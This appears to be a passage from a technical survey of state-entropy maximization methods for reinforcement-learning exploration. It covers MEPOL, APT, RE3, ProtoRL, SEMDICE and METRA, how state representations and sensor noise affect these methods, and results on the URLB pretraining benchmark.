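Importance weights become unreliable when the two policies differ a lot. If π′ makes every action on one 400-step path 10% more likely, the last state on that path gets a weight of 1.1⁴⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁶, before rescaling, and may outweigh all the others. MEPOL therefore stops after a small change to the policy, discards the data and collects new episodes. This makes it accurate, but it needs many episodes.

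Mutti and colleagues compared it with MaxEnt, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, using 5 million samples for MountainCar and 20 million for each of two simulated robots. The table gives the state entropies they calculated by dividing two dimensions of the state into cells.

| Environment | MEPOL | MaxEnt | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 4.31 | 3.36 | 1.98 |
| Ant | 3.67 | 1.92 | 1.86 |
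| Humanoid | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

For the ant, these entropies are equivalent to visiting about 39 cells equally often for MEPOL, 7 for MaxEnt and 6 for random actions. The MaxEnt agent drew a new policy from its mixture at every step, as in the original code, although the theory requires following one policy for a whole episode. Mutti and colleagues report that following one policy per episode performed even worse.

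The pretrained policies also helped with tasks that give a reward only at the goal. An ant that started upside down could right itself before receiving any task reward. For two other tasks, walking far away and standing up, Mutti and colleagues used policies pretrained to spread out over spatial coordinates alone, which suited those tasks. Policies pretrained on more of the state also worked, but learned more slowly.

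Episode length also matters. In a four-room grid world, a policy trained for 200-step episodes concentrated on easy-to-reach places and covered the rooms poorly when it ran for longer.

### Measuring distances between images

MEPOL compares positions and joint angles directly, but comparing images pixel by pixel works less well. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space had similar background colours but not necessarily similar robot poses. Agents that see images therefore use an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, and measure distances between the lists. These agents get no reward for exploring differences that the encoder discards.

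APT (active pre-training), the method of Liu and Abbeel, trains its encoder by contrastive learning. It makes two slightly shifted or recoloured copies of each image, and trains the encoder to place the two copies close together and far from other images. The encoder's output z has 15 numbers, and the reward is

r = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖¹⁵),

where the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours. Liu and Abbeel found that averaging over the neighbours gave steadier results than using only the k-th. The power of 15 comes from the volume formula, and together with the added 1 it makes the reward very uneven. If all k neighbours are at a distance of 0.5, the reward is 0.00003. At a distance of 1 it is 0.69, and at 2 it is 10.4. APT then divides the reward by its running average.

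Liu and Abbeel pretrained APT on Atari video games for 250 million steps without the score, then trained it for 100,000 steps with the score. On a scale where random play is 0% and an expert human is 100%, its median over 26 games was 47.5%. DrQ, the learning algorithm that APT builds on, reached 26.8% without pretraining. APT reached human level in 12 of the full set of 57 games. The pretraining was 2,500 times as long as the training with scores, so the result matters mainly where experience without a reward is easy to collect.

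Two further tests show that the entropy reward itself contributed. When Liu and Abbeel replaced the nearest neighbours with randomly chosen states, the median fell to 20.8%. In Ms. Pac-Man, an APT agent reached almost 27 times as many distinct game memory states as an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

RE3 (random encoders for efficient exploration), the method of Seo and colleagues, uses an encoder with random weights that are never trained. Similar images still tend to produce similar outputs because of the way convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels. In images of a one-legged simulated robot, nearest neighbours in a random encoder's output space had similar poses. Because the encoder is fixed, the distance between two given images never changes, which makes RE3's reward more stable than one based on an encoder that is still learning.

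In most of their experiments, Seo and colleagues added the RE3 reward to a task reward. On a simulated running task with sparse rewards, the agent's average return was 601.6 with RE3, while two standard algorithms without it failed. In a MiniGrid puzzle where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the average return was 0.49 with RE3 and 0.20 with a reward for prediction error. RE3 also needed about half as much computation as a version with an encoder trained to infer which action connects two images.

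The two papers' results conflict on whether training the encoder helps. Seo and colleagues found that a random encoder worked better than a contrastive one, both on simulated robots and on Atari games. But when Liu and Abbeel gave APT a fixed random encoder, its median Atari score fell from 47.5% to 33.2%. The experiments differ in several ways, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. For instance, Seo and colleagues' Atari agents received the exploration reward together with the game score, while APT explored first and received the game score only afterwards.

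In *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, Park and Lee (2026) use RE3's estimate to measure how new a state is, but reward the agent for being at the edge of the region it has explored, where some actions lead to much newer states than others. On a walking task with sparse rewards, their agent reached an average return of 706, while an agent with RE3's own reward failed to learn the task.

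### Choosing which states to compare

APT, RE3 and ProtoRL (described below) all keep a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions that the agent reuses for training. Searching the whole buffer for neighbours can be slow, so APT searches a random minibatch. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* that this makes the reward noisy, especially in newly discovered places.

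Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 states, 100 of them from a new room, and the minibatch is a random sample of 512. The minibatch has a 60% chance of containing no state from the new room. With k = 1, a visit to that room then earns a large reward 60% of the time and a small one otherwise, depending only on which states were sampled.

RE3 avoids this by searching the whole buffer. The search is practical because RE3 stores the encoder's short output for each image and never has to recalculate it.

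ProtoRL, a method by Yarats and colleagues, makes the comparison set more balanced. Along with its encoder, it learns 512 prototypes, each the centre of a cluster of similar images. It draws the same number of stored states for each prototype, up to 2,048 in total, and looks for neighbours among them, so a rarely visited region with its own prototype is always represented. Yarats and colleagues found that this gave more stable estimates than random sampling.

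ProtoRL's reward is the distance to the k-th neighbour, without a logarithm, which makes it closer to a reward for Rényi entropy than to one for Shannon entropy. If states vary in p dimensions, this distance is roughly proportional to d(s)^(−1/p), and the reward for Rényi entropy of order α is d(s)^(α − 1). The exponents match when α = 1 − 1/p, which is 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.9 in ten. ProtoRL should therefore give rare states more weight than a logarithmic reward would, but the difference shrinks as p grows.

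Yarats and colleagues tested ProtoRL on eight simulated control tasks, with 500,000 steps of pretraining followed by 500,000 steps with the task reward. It did better than APT on all eight, and on six it also did better than DrQ trained on the task reward for the full million steps. But ProtoRL carries over only the encoder and the prototypes to the new task, and it keeps adding the exploration reward while it learns the task. The results therefore do not show how good its pretrained policy was.

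### The buffer's entropy is not the policy's entropy

A replay buffer contains states from every policy the agent has used so far. APT and ProtoRL measure distances to stored states, so they estimate how rare a state is in the buffer, not how rarely the current policy visits it.

Suppose an environment has two rooms, and the buffer contains 900 visits to the left room and 100 to the right. If the reward is −log of a room's share of the buffer, it is 2.30 in the right room and 0.11 in the left, so the best policy always goes right and has a state entropy of zero. Once the buffer contains 900 visits to each room, the buffer's entropy is at its maximum of log 2, and the reward is the same in both rooms. Always going right then gets as much reward as any other policy, even though it never visits the left room.

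If the agent will start its next task from the final policy, it matters whether the estimate describes the current policy. MEPOL estimates the entropy of the states the current policy visits, but has to keep collecting new data. SEMDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, estimates the same entropy by reusing old data.

SEMDICE searches for the best achievable distribution d(s, a) instead of adjusting a policy step by step. It describes this distribution by the ratio

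w(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_D(s, a),

where d_D is the distribution of the stored data. A ratio of 2 means that the target policy visits the pair twice as often as it appears in the buffer. The objective is

H(d) − c D(d ‖ d_D),

where H is the state entropy, D measures how far d is from the stored data, and the constant c sets the strength of this penalty.

The distribution d also has to satisfy the flow equations, which involve transition probabilities that the agent does not know. Lee and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of turning constraints into prices. The price μ(s) acts as a reward for visiting s, and ν(s) acts as the value of being there. The quantity

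e(s, a) = μ(s) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s)

then says how much better or worse than break-even an action is. At the solution, μ(s) = −log d(s) − 1, which is the gradient of the entropy that Hazan and colleagues use as a reward. Here, though, d is the distribution of the target policy. SEMDICE finds the reward and the policy together, so it has no need to treat the buffer as a stand-in for the policy.

With the penalty that Lee and colleagues use, the ratio w is 1 + e/c if e is positive and exp(e/c) if e is negative. Suppose c = 0.5 and the buffer contains, for some state, 80 moves left with e = −0.5 and 20 moves right with e = 0.5. The ratios are 0.37 and 2, so the adjusted totals are 29 and 40, and the new policy moves right 58% of the time.

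Finding μ and ν is a convex minimization problem, so in a small environment the agent cannot get stuck at a poor solution. In tests on 100 small random environments, SEMDICE converged to the maximum-entropy policy, even when a random policy had collected all the data. A method that used only fresh data could also reach that policy, but needed about 100 times as many samples.

In larger environments, neural networks represent μ and ν, and the problem is no longer convex in their weights. SEMDICE also replaces the average over next states with the single next state in the data, which is exact only in deterministic environments. It still uses nearest neighbours to estimate the buffer's density, because it has to approximate a sum over all states from the stored ones. Lee and colleagues argue that the error from this estimate disappears as the estimate improves, whereas a method that rewards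 rarity in the buffer would have the wrong objective even with a perfect estimate. They have not proved that the neural-network version converges.

On MountainCar, Lee and colleagues saved each agent's policy after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps and drew 30,000 states from each saved policy. SEMDICE covered more of the space each time and settled on one policy, while the policies of APT, ProtoRL and MEPOL kept changing which parts of the space they visited. But SEMDICE cannot plan visits to states missing from the buffer, because it multiplies each state's probability in the buffer by a ratio, and for a missing state that probability is zero. The agent still has to find new states while it collects data.

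### Rewarding variety in future visits

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, reward an action for the variety of what the agent will visit afterwards. The designers choose some features z of the state and action, such as the agent's position. For each state and action, the agent learns the distribution

q(z | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t − 1) P(zₜ = z | s, a), with t running from 1 to infinity,

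where zₜ is the feature t steps later. The reward for taking action a in state s is the entropy of this distribution, apart from a constant, if the designers want all features visited equally.

An agent that picks one of two rooms at random and stays there covers both rooms evenly over many episodes. But once it has entered a room, its future contains only that room, so its reward is zero. An agent that moves back and forth between the rooms keeps earning a reward. The objective therefore favours variety within an episode, without the explicit memory that some earlier methods need.

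The agent can use old transitions to learn q, the distribution of future features from the present state. This distribution is a mixture of the next feature, with weight 1 − γ, and the distribution of future features from the next state, with weight γ. Bolland and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this rule converges to the correct q. They also prove that the average reward is at most the entropy of the agent's overall visits if the starting states are typical of the states it visits later.

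They tested the method on MiniGrid mazes, with the agent's position as the feature. Their agent learned faster than one that maximized the entropy of its overall visits, and it usually visited a wider variety of positions within an episode, at least until late in training. The other agent ended up spreading its visits slightly more evenly over many episodes. When the agents also had a task reward, most methods performed about equally well.

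Bolland and colleagues found that learning became unstable when γ was close to 1, where the agent has to predict furthest ahead. They also left out some importance weights to reduce noise, so q depends partly on the policies that collected the data. With position as the feature, q is a distribution over a short list of grid cells. The experiments do not show how well the method would work if the agent had to predict a distribution over images.

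### Which guarantees are lost

Hazan and colleagues' proof assumes that the reward stays fixed while the agent plans for it. In APT, RE3 and ProtoRL, the reward changes with every batch of new data, and in APT and ProtoRL the encoder changes as well. Liu and Abbeel call this one of the main difficulties of their method. These agents also keep only their latest policy, but the proof applies to a mixture of all the policies so far.

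The proof also requires a planner that comes within a known distance of the best policy for each reward, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. If the estimated entropy stops rising, it is impossible to tell from the estimate alone whether the agent has reached the maximum or failed to learn a difficult route to somewhere new.

Estimation gets harder as dimensions increase. The nearest-neighbour formula assumes the density is about the same throughout each ball. With a million random samples in a square, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is less than a thousandth of the square's side. With the same number in a 24-dimensional cube, it is about 0.85 of the cube's side, so each ball stretches across much of the space. Halving that distance would take more than a million times as many samples.

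Mutti and colleagues found that MEPOL still learned well with 24 dimensions, and even in a grid world with 200. One likely reason is that an agent's states often vary in far fewer dimensions than are used to describe them. A robot's joints, for example, move together. Another likely reason is that the agent only has to compare how widely two policies spread out, and an inaccurate estimate can still rank them correctly. But the high-dimensional tests mostly measured success with the same nearest-neighbour estimate, so the results do not show how much of the space the agents covered.

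A limited number of samples also caps the reward an agent can assign to a rare state. In the example of the door that rarely opens, an agent that maximizes Shannon entropy needs a reward of 46.7 for reaching the garden before the door is worth trying. A state that appears once in a million samples has an estimated share of one millionth, which gives a reward of only log 1,000,000, or 13.8. An agent that relied on such estimates would therefore choose the door even less often than the exact maximum-entropy policy, which chooses it about once in 10¹⁹ times. Until the agent reaches the garden by accident, it has no sample from which to calculate a reward.

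## What can the chosen description of states hide?

An agent that maximizes entropy spreads its visits evenly over the numbers that describe its states. Describing the same environment differently can therefore change which behaviour is best. The agent gains nothing by visiting states that differ only in ways the description leaves out.

### The same behaviour in different coordinates

Renaming the states in a finite list doesn't change the entropy, but changing the description of a continuous state can. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor, between 1 and 10 metres from the end wall. One policy spends its time evenly between 1 and 2 metres from the wall, and another between 5 and 10 metres. If the state is the distance x, their entropies are log 1 = 0 and log 5 = 1.61, so the second policy scores higher.

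Now suppose the robot has a camera instead, and the state is the apparent height of a mark on the wall, which is proportional to u = 1/x. The entropies become −0.77 and −2.38 (the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative), so the first policy scores higher. The general rule is

H(u) = H(x) + E[log |du/dx|],

where the last term measures how much the new description stretches the places the agent visits. An agent that maximizes the entropy of x spends 11% of its time between 1 and 2 metres from the wall. If it maximizes the entropy of u, it spends 56% of its time there.

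Changing units scales every region of the state space by the same factor. Converting a joint angle from radians to degrees adds log 57.3 ≈ 4.05 to the entropy of every policy, so the ranking of policies by entropy stays the same. This holds only for the exact entropy, and an estimate from a limited number of samples can depend heavily on the units.

For example, suppose the state consists of a robot's position in metres and the angle of one joint, and the reward is log(1 + R), where R is the distance to the nearest neighbour. Under one policy, the robot walks 10 metres with the joint still, and the agent records a state every metre. Under another, the robot stands still and turns the joint from 0° to 60°, and the agent records a state every 6°.

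| Unit for the joint | Reward for walking | Reward for turning the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Radians | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Degrees | 0.69 | 1.95 |

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units but can also hide real differences. *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026), a study of simulated human movement, estimates the entropy of 15 joint velocities after standardizing them separately for each learning method. If one method moved every joint twice as fast as another, its exact entropy would be 15 log 2 = 10.4 higher, but standardizing would cancel this difference. The study also counts visits in a grid whose cells are the same for all methods, which preserves differences in speed.

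### Jittering a joint instead of crossing a room

Even when entropy is computed exactly, an agent can raise it more by moving a joint than by crossing a room. If a policy spreads its time evenly over a range of positions and, independently, a range of joint angles, its entropy is the log of the product of the two ranges. An agent that stays within a 1-metre range and moves the joint through 60° has an entropy of log 60 = 4.09. If it walks the full 10 metres with a steady gait that keeps the joint within a 5° range, its entropy is log 50 = 3.91. The first agent has the higher entropy, although it visits only a tenth of the room.

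Doing both would score higher still, at log 600 = 6.40, but an agent can discover the jitter long before it learns to walk. Extra joints make the problem worse. For a robot with eight joints, widening each joint's range by a third adds as much entropy as covering 10 metres of floor instead of 1.

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found this kind of behaviour in a simulated ant with a 29-dimensional state. They tested several pure exploration methods, including APT, which rewards distance to the nearest neighbours. The ants mostly moved chaotically and failed to cover the floor, even though coverage counted every place reached in any training episode. They argue that this happens because no agent can try all the combinations of joint angles and positions. *Lambda-Hold Control* divides each of the 15 joint velocities into only four bins, which gives about 1.1 billion cells, and no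 method reached more than a small fraction of them.

The simplest remedy is to choose by hand which features to include in the entropy. For their ant, Mutti and colleagues maximized the entropy of only seven numbers, three for the torso's position and four for its orientation, and left out joint angles and velocities. They doubt that using as many features as possible is always best, because spreading out over some features can reduce the spread over others. But choosing by hand requires the designers to know in advance which features will matter.

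A designer can also specify how similar any two states are. *Geometric Entropic Exploration* (2021) uses a version of entropy that counts a visit to one state partly as a visit to similar states. Suppose two of three states are effectively identical and the third is completely different. Ordinary entropy is highest when the agent spends a third of its time in each state. The similarity-based version is highest when the agent spends half its time in the third state and half in the other two combined. The designer again has to make the choice, this time by supplying the similarity function.

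### Noise that looks like novelty

In the noisy-television problem, a television that shows random images gives an agent an endless supply of new observations. If several rooms are equally easy to reach and a screen adds entropy h to the observations in one of them, the entropy-maximizing agent spends eʰ times as long in that room as in an otherwise identical one. A light that is randomly on or off makes the agent spend twice as long there, and ten such lights make it spend 1,024 times as long.

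Noise with the same distribution in every state adds equally to the exact entropy of every policy, but it can still overwhelm a nearest-neighbour estimate. Two colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, with every number random between 0 and 1, are typically about 59 apart, and the nearest of a million earlier images is still about 58 away. If a robot's movement changes 5% of the numbers in an ordinary image by 0.5, the distance is only 16. An agent that compares raw pixels would therefore keep scoring static as more novel than its own movements.

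Most experiments on this problem use rewards for prediction error. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, and found that this randomness can be a problem for curious agents. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent could look at a white-noise image at any time. The reward came from random network distillation, in which one network is trained to predict the output of another that has fixed random weights. The reward was highest when the agent looked at the noise. Adding a memory of past surprises reduced the distraction but did not remove it.

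*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that maximizing state entropy can favour noise. In the paper's three-state environment, one action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, but every policy that maximizes state entropy goes to a random, uninformative state and stays there.

A simpler case shows why this can happen. Suppose that looking behind a curtain always leads to state 1 in one possible world and always to state 2 in another, while tossing a coin leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. The agent can learn which world it is in only by looking. But looking adds no entropy, because its outcome is fixed in each world, while tossing the coin adds log 2.

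Viteri and colleagues count one policy as exploring better than another if an algorithm could simulate the second policy's data from the first's, but not the reverse. By this standard, a reward for the total information gained about which world is real always ranks the better explorer higher. This requires a finite list of possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability, and no discounting. These results concern exact optima, not what a neural network would learn.

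*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error over time. Static stays unpredictable, so its prediction error should soon stop falling and earn no more reward. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) instead separates the unpredictable part of each outcome from the part the agent could still learn, including when the agent's own actions cause the noise. Both remedies are designed for agents that learn to predict, but an agent that uses distances between states needs an encoder that removes the noise.

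### Encoders that merge states

An inverse-dynamics encoder learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations, so it can ignore TV static that appears whatever the agent does. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture is evidence that it pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to represent the picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this weakness. The encoder can also drop too much, including the position of an object the agent can't move, since that position may not help to infer actions.

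Contrastive encoders, such as the one in APT, rely on the assumption that shifting or recolouring an image changes nothing that matters. Recolouring would teach the encoder to ignore the difference between a red key and a blue one, and small shifts could teach it to ignore an object's movement by a few pixels. But contrastive training does not teach the encoder to ignore visual static, because static makes each image easy to tell from the others.

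Random encoders, such as the one in RE3, avoid these problems because they have no training objective. But if the distances between their outputs are roughly proportional to those between the images, small objects will have little effect on the reward. Suppose a 4 × 4 pixel object appears in a new place, changing 96 of the image's 21,168 numbers by 0.5. Adding this change to the robot's movement in the earlier example increases the distance from 16.3 to 17.0, which raises the agent's reward, log(1 + R), by only 0.04.

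Other encoders use the task to decide which differences matter. A bisimulation distance treats two states as similar if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states:

d(s₁, s₂) = c_R |r(s₁) − r(s₂)| + c_T W(s₁, s₂),

where W is the distance between the distributions of next states, measured with d itself, and c_T is less than 1. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, point out that the largest distance is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest difference in reward. Without a reward, every distance is therefore zero and all states merge. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that such encoders can also collapse when rewards are merely sparse.

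Liang and colleagues keep the distances between states above zero by replacing the actual rewards with random samples from a reward predictor. Their agent explored better than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks and mazes, but it learned from a task reward. Without a task reward, the predictor's noise would still separate the states. But if the noise were equally large everywhere, every pair of states would be the same distance apart, so the distances would not show which differences matter.

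### Measuring distance in time steps

In METRA, the distance between two states is the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This does not depend on units or on how many pixels change. METRA trains an encoder φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, with the constraint that a single step can change the output by at most 1. At the start of each episode, it draws a random direction z, and for each step from s to s′ the agent receives

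r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The agent therefore learns to move as far as possible in each direction. If a joint swings from one extreme to the other in 10 steps, the extremes can be at most 10 apart in the encoder's output. If crossing a room takes 200 steps, its two ends can be up to 200 apart. With only two output numbers, the encoder represents the ant's position on the floor and leaves out most leg poses. A television that can switch between any two images in one step should also give the agent little reward, although Park and colleagues did not test this.

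METRA learns a set of skills rather than maximizing state entropy. Park and colleagues found that it achieved higher coverage than the pure exploration methods in most of their environments, given the same computing time. It was also the first unsupervised method to learn varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid from images alone. For the walking robots, however, coverage meant how far they travelled, which is the kind of variety METRA favours, and different leg poses did not count.

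Distance in time steps can also hide important differences between states. Two states that differ only in the position of a light switch are at most one unit apart if the agent can flip the switch in one step, however much depends on the switch. METRA also assumes that returning takes about as long as going. If a robot can fall off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, METRA treats the top and bottom as at most one step apart. It also assumes that each observation reveals the full state. For the quadruped and humanoid, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the images would show where the robots were.

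### When the agent sees only part of the state

In a partially observable environment, a sensor gives the agent an observation X that depends on the true state S, perhaps with some noise. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when an agent that maximizes the entropy of its observations also spreads its visits over the true states. They prove that

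H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S),

where H(X | S) is the average entropy of the sensor's output when the state is known. In other words, any variety in the observations that the sensor's noise can't explain must come from the states.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, and its sensor reports the correct cell 90% of the time and otherwise one of the four neighbouring cells with equal probability. If we ignore the edges, the entropy of the observation given the state, H(X | S), is 0.46 nats. If the observations have an entropy of 3.10 nats, the states must have an entropy of at least 2.64 nats, equivalent to visiting 14 cells equally often. If the sensor instead reports a cell uniformly at random, H(X | S) is log 25 and the lower bound falls to zero.

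A noiseless sensor can hide just as much by merging states. If every state looks the same, every policy has an observation entropy of zero and is therefore optimal. If the agent sees only which of four rooms it is in, the highest possible observation entropy is log 4 = 1.39. With nine cells in each room, the state entropy could be as high as log 36 = 3.58, but an agent maximizing observation entropy has no reason to move around within a room.

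In grid-world tests, maximizing observation entropy worked almost as well as maximizing state entropy when the sensor was accurate, but much worse when it was noisy. In a third grid, where the sensor was accurate in some places and almost random in others, a penalty for unreliable observations brought the agent closer to the result it could have achieved by seeing the true state. Calculating this penalty requires knowing how the sensor behaves in each state.

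An agent can also combine its observations with a memory of its actions. If it remembers which door it entered a room through and how many steps it has taken since, it may know which cell it is in even if it sees only the room number. The agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. In *How to Explore with Belief*, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024) draw a state from the belief at each step and maximize the entropy of the sampled states over an episode.

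Rewarding the entropy of believed states gives the agent an incentive to stay uncertain, which Zamboni and colleagues call the hallucination problem. Suppose there are four cells. If an agent stands still but has no idea where it is, states sampled from its belief cover all four cells equally and have an entropy of 1.39 nats, while its true states have an entropy of zero. An agent that visits all four cells equally often and always knows where it is scores 1.39 on both. To favour the second agent, Zamboni and colleagues subtract from the objective, at each step, a penalty proportional to the entropy of the agent's belief, which is always zero for the second agent.

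The experiments tested these objectives in small grids where the agent saw a noisy position, only the room number, or only which half of the grid it was in. When observations were poor, agents that maximized belief entropy spread their visits more evenly over the true states than agents that maximized observation entropy. Agents trained without the penalty hallucinated severely, and adding it always either sped up learning or improved the final result.

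The method needs a list of the possible states and a good way to calculate beliefs. The main tests used exact beliefs. When Zamboni and colleagues added random errors to the beliefs, small errors made little difference. Agents with the penalty handled larger errors much better than agents without it.

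## What have the pretraining benchmarks shown?

Researchers chose their own robots, learning algorithms and training times when testing most of the deep-learning methods, so the published scores are hard to compare. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, in which an agent explores a simulated environment without a reward and then has a short time to learn a task there. Later methods have nearly solved the benchmark, mostly by making better use of what the agent had learned rather than by exploring more evenly.

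### How the benchmark works

URLB has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- The walker has two legs and moves in a vertical plane. Its tasks are to stand, walk, run and flip.
- The quadruped moves in three dimensions. Its tasks are to stand, walk, run and jump.
- The Jaco arm has six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Its tasks are to reach a target at the top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.

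Laskin and colleagues pretrain each agent on an intrinsic reward and save its neural networks after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. For each task, they load the saved networks into a new agent with an empty replay buffer and train it for 100,000 steps with the task reward. They divide its score by that of an agent trained on the task from scratch for 2 million steps. A result of 100% means that the pretrained agent matched the other agent's score with a twentieth of the training steps on the task. Laskin and colleagues count the benchmark as solved when agents get close to 100%.

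Laskin and colleagues compared eight methods that differ only in the intrinsic reward and the networks needed to compute it. All eight use the learning algorithm DDPG when the agent receives coordinates, such as joint angles, and a version of it called DrQ-v2 when the agent receives images.

- Three methods reward what the agent cannot yet predict. ICM and RND (random network distillation) use prediction error, and Disagreement uses the variance among the predictions of five models.
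- APT and ProtoRL maximize state entropy.
- Three methods learn skills. DIAYN rewards states that reveal which skill the agent is following. SMM (state marginal matching) adds a reward for states that are rare under a density model, and APS combines APT's entropy reward with a reward for predictable skills.

With ten random seeds for each task, the whole comparison took about 8,000 runs.

### No method solved it in 2021

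The best of the eight methods reached 40–70% of full performance. The table shows results for agents that received coordinates and pretrained for 2 million steps. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) reran URLB's code for *CIC*, and the percentages are averages calculated from their task scores.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 73% | 78% | 45% | 65% |
| ProtoRL | 68% | 59% | 67% | 65% |
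| RND | 69% | 67% | 53% | 63% |
| Disagreement | 50% | 43% | 60% | 51% |
| No pretraining | 69% | 28% | 49% | 49% |
| APS | 51% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| DIAYN | 45% | 71% | 15% | 44% |
| ICM | 59% | 20% | 49% | 43% |
| SMM | 71% | 11% | 21% | 34% |

The two entropy methods scored highest, but RND was only two points behind. Four of the eight methods did worse than no pretraining. For the walker, even APT gained only four points over an agent that started from random networks. Entropy pretraining made a large difference only for the quadruped.

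Agents that received images did much worse. On all eight walker and quadruped tasks, APT with images scored lower than an agent without pretraining. On the walker's walking task, for example, it scored 35 points, compared with 141 without pretraining and 971 for full performance. ProtoRL raised the walker's average from 13% to 29% but lowered the quadruped's from 25% to 21%.

These results may be due more to the encoder than to the entropy objective. URLB's version of APT trains its encoder to predict the next state and to infer the agent's actions, whereas Liu and Abbeel used contrastive learning.

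Laskin and colleagues name ICM as the leading method for images. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks Disagreement first, with an average of 39%, and averaging the published task scores gives the same figure. Neither ICM nor Disagreement maximizes state entropy.

### Longer pretraining could make agents worse

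Laskin and colleagues looked at 18 combinations of method type, agent body and input. In nine of them, longer pretraining either brought no improvement or lowered the score, even though more time to explore ought to help. They consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods.

The pattern for coordinates is clearer when each body is considered separately. The next table compares the original URLB paper's scores after 100,000 pretraining steps with scores from the 2022 reruns after 2 million.

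| Method and pretraining | Walker | Quadruped | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT, 100,000 steps | 78% | 34% | 71% |
| APT, 2 million steps | 73% | 78% | 45% |
| ProtoRL, 100,000 steps | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| ProtoRL, 2 million steps | 68% | 59% | 67% |
| APS, 100,000 steps | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| APS, 2 million steps | 51% | 48% | 38% |

Longer pretraining more than doubled APT's score on the quadruped but lowered it by 26 points on the arm. APS got worse on all twelve tasks. After only 100,000 steps, APS averaged 74%, higher than any of the eight methods averaged after 2 million.

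Rajeswar and colleagues have a likely explanation for the arm results. The tasks have sparse rewards, so the agent gets no reward until it is near the target. They tested one version of the tasks with a smaller rewarded area and one with a larger area. The smaller the area, the more performance an agent lost by starting from a pretrained exploration policy instead of a random one. From watching the robots, they believe that exploration policies often move the arm far from its starting position, usually away from the target. A random policy stays nearby and finds the reward sooner.

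Their test averaged over several exploration methods and used a different kind of agent from URLB's, so it does not isolate the effect of entropy. Still, it counts against the intuition that an agent that already goes everywhere will quickly find even a very sparse reward. An agent that spreads its visits over a huge space spends little time in any one place, so random movement is a better way to find a target near the start.

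### Combining entropy with skills

In 2021, the skill-learning methods did worst as a group. Laskin, Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods' small number of skills. In their example, an agent with four skills on a grid of 100 cells can make the skills perfectly distinguishable just by moving to a different neighbouring cell with each one.

Their own method, CIC (contrastive intrinsic control), describes each skill by 64 numbers between 0 and 1. It aims to maximize

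I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ | z),

where τ is a transition (a pair of successive states) and z is the skill. H(τ) is high when the agent's transitions vary a lot overall, and H(τ | z) is low when each skill leads to predictable transitions. An encoder learns by contrastive training to match transitions with the skills that produced them. The reward is APT's nearest-neighbour entropy estimate, applied to the encoder's output. When a task arrives, the agent spends the first 4,000 of its 100,000 steps trying different skills, and then continues with the one that earned the most.

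With coordinates as input, CIC averaged 76%, scoring 82% on the walker, 73% on the quadruped and 74% on the arm. Laskin, Liu and colleagues prefer the average of the middle half of all runs, which is less sensitive to outliers. By that measure, CIC scored 77%, while APT and ProtoRL both scored 65%. APT still did slightly better than CIC on the quadruped.

Adding a skill term to the entropy reward did not clearly help in tests on eight tasks with three seeds each. Entropy alone scored 0.78, and the three combinations scored 0.77, 0.71 and 0.62. The difference between 0.78 and 0.77 is too small to mean much.

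In a test with the quadruped, the pretrained policy collapsed without contrastive training of the encoder, and also when a skill reward replaced the entropy reward. State entropy was therefore a useful objective here, provided it was measured in a suitable representation of the states. The experiments used only coordinates, so they do not show whether CIC can learn such a representation from images.

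More recent work has also improved pure entropy maximization. Lee and colleagues tested SEMDICE, which estimates the entropy of the current policy instead of the replay buffer, on all twelve URLB tasks with ten seeds each. After 2 million steps of pretraining, it adapted to the tasks better than APT, ProtoRL and the three methods based on prediction, but not as well as CIC.

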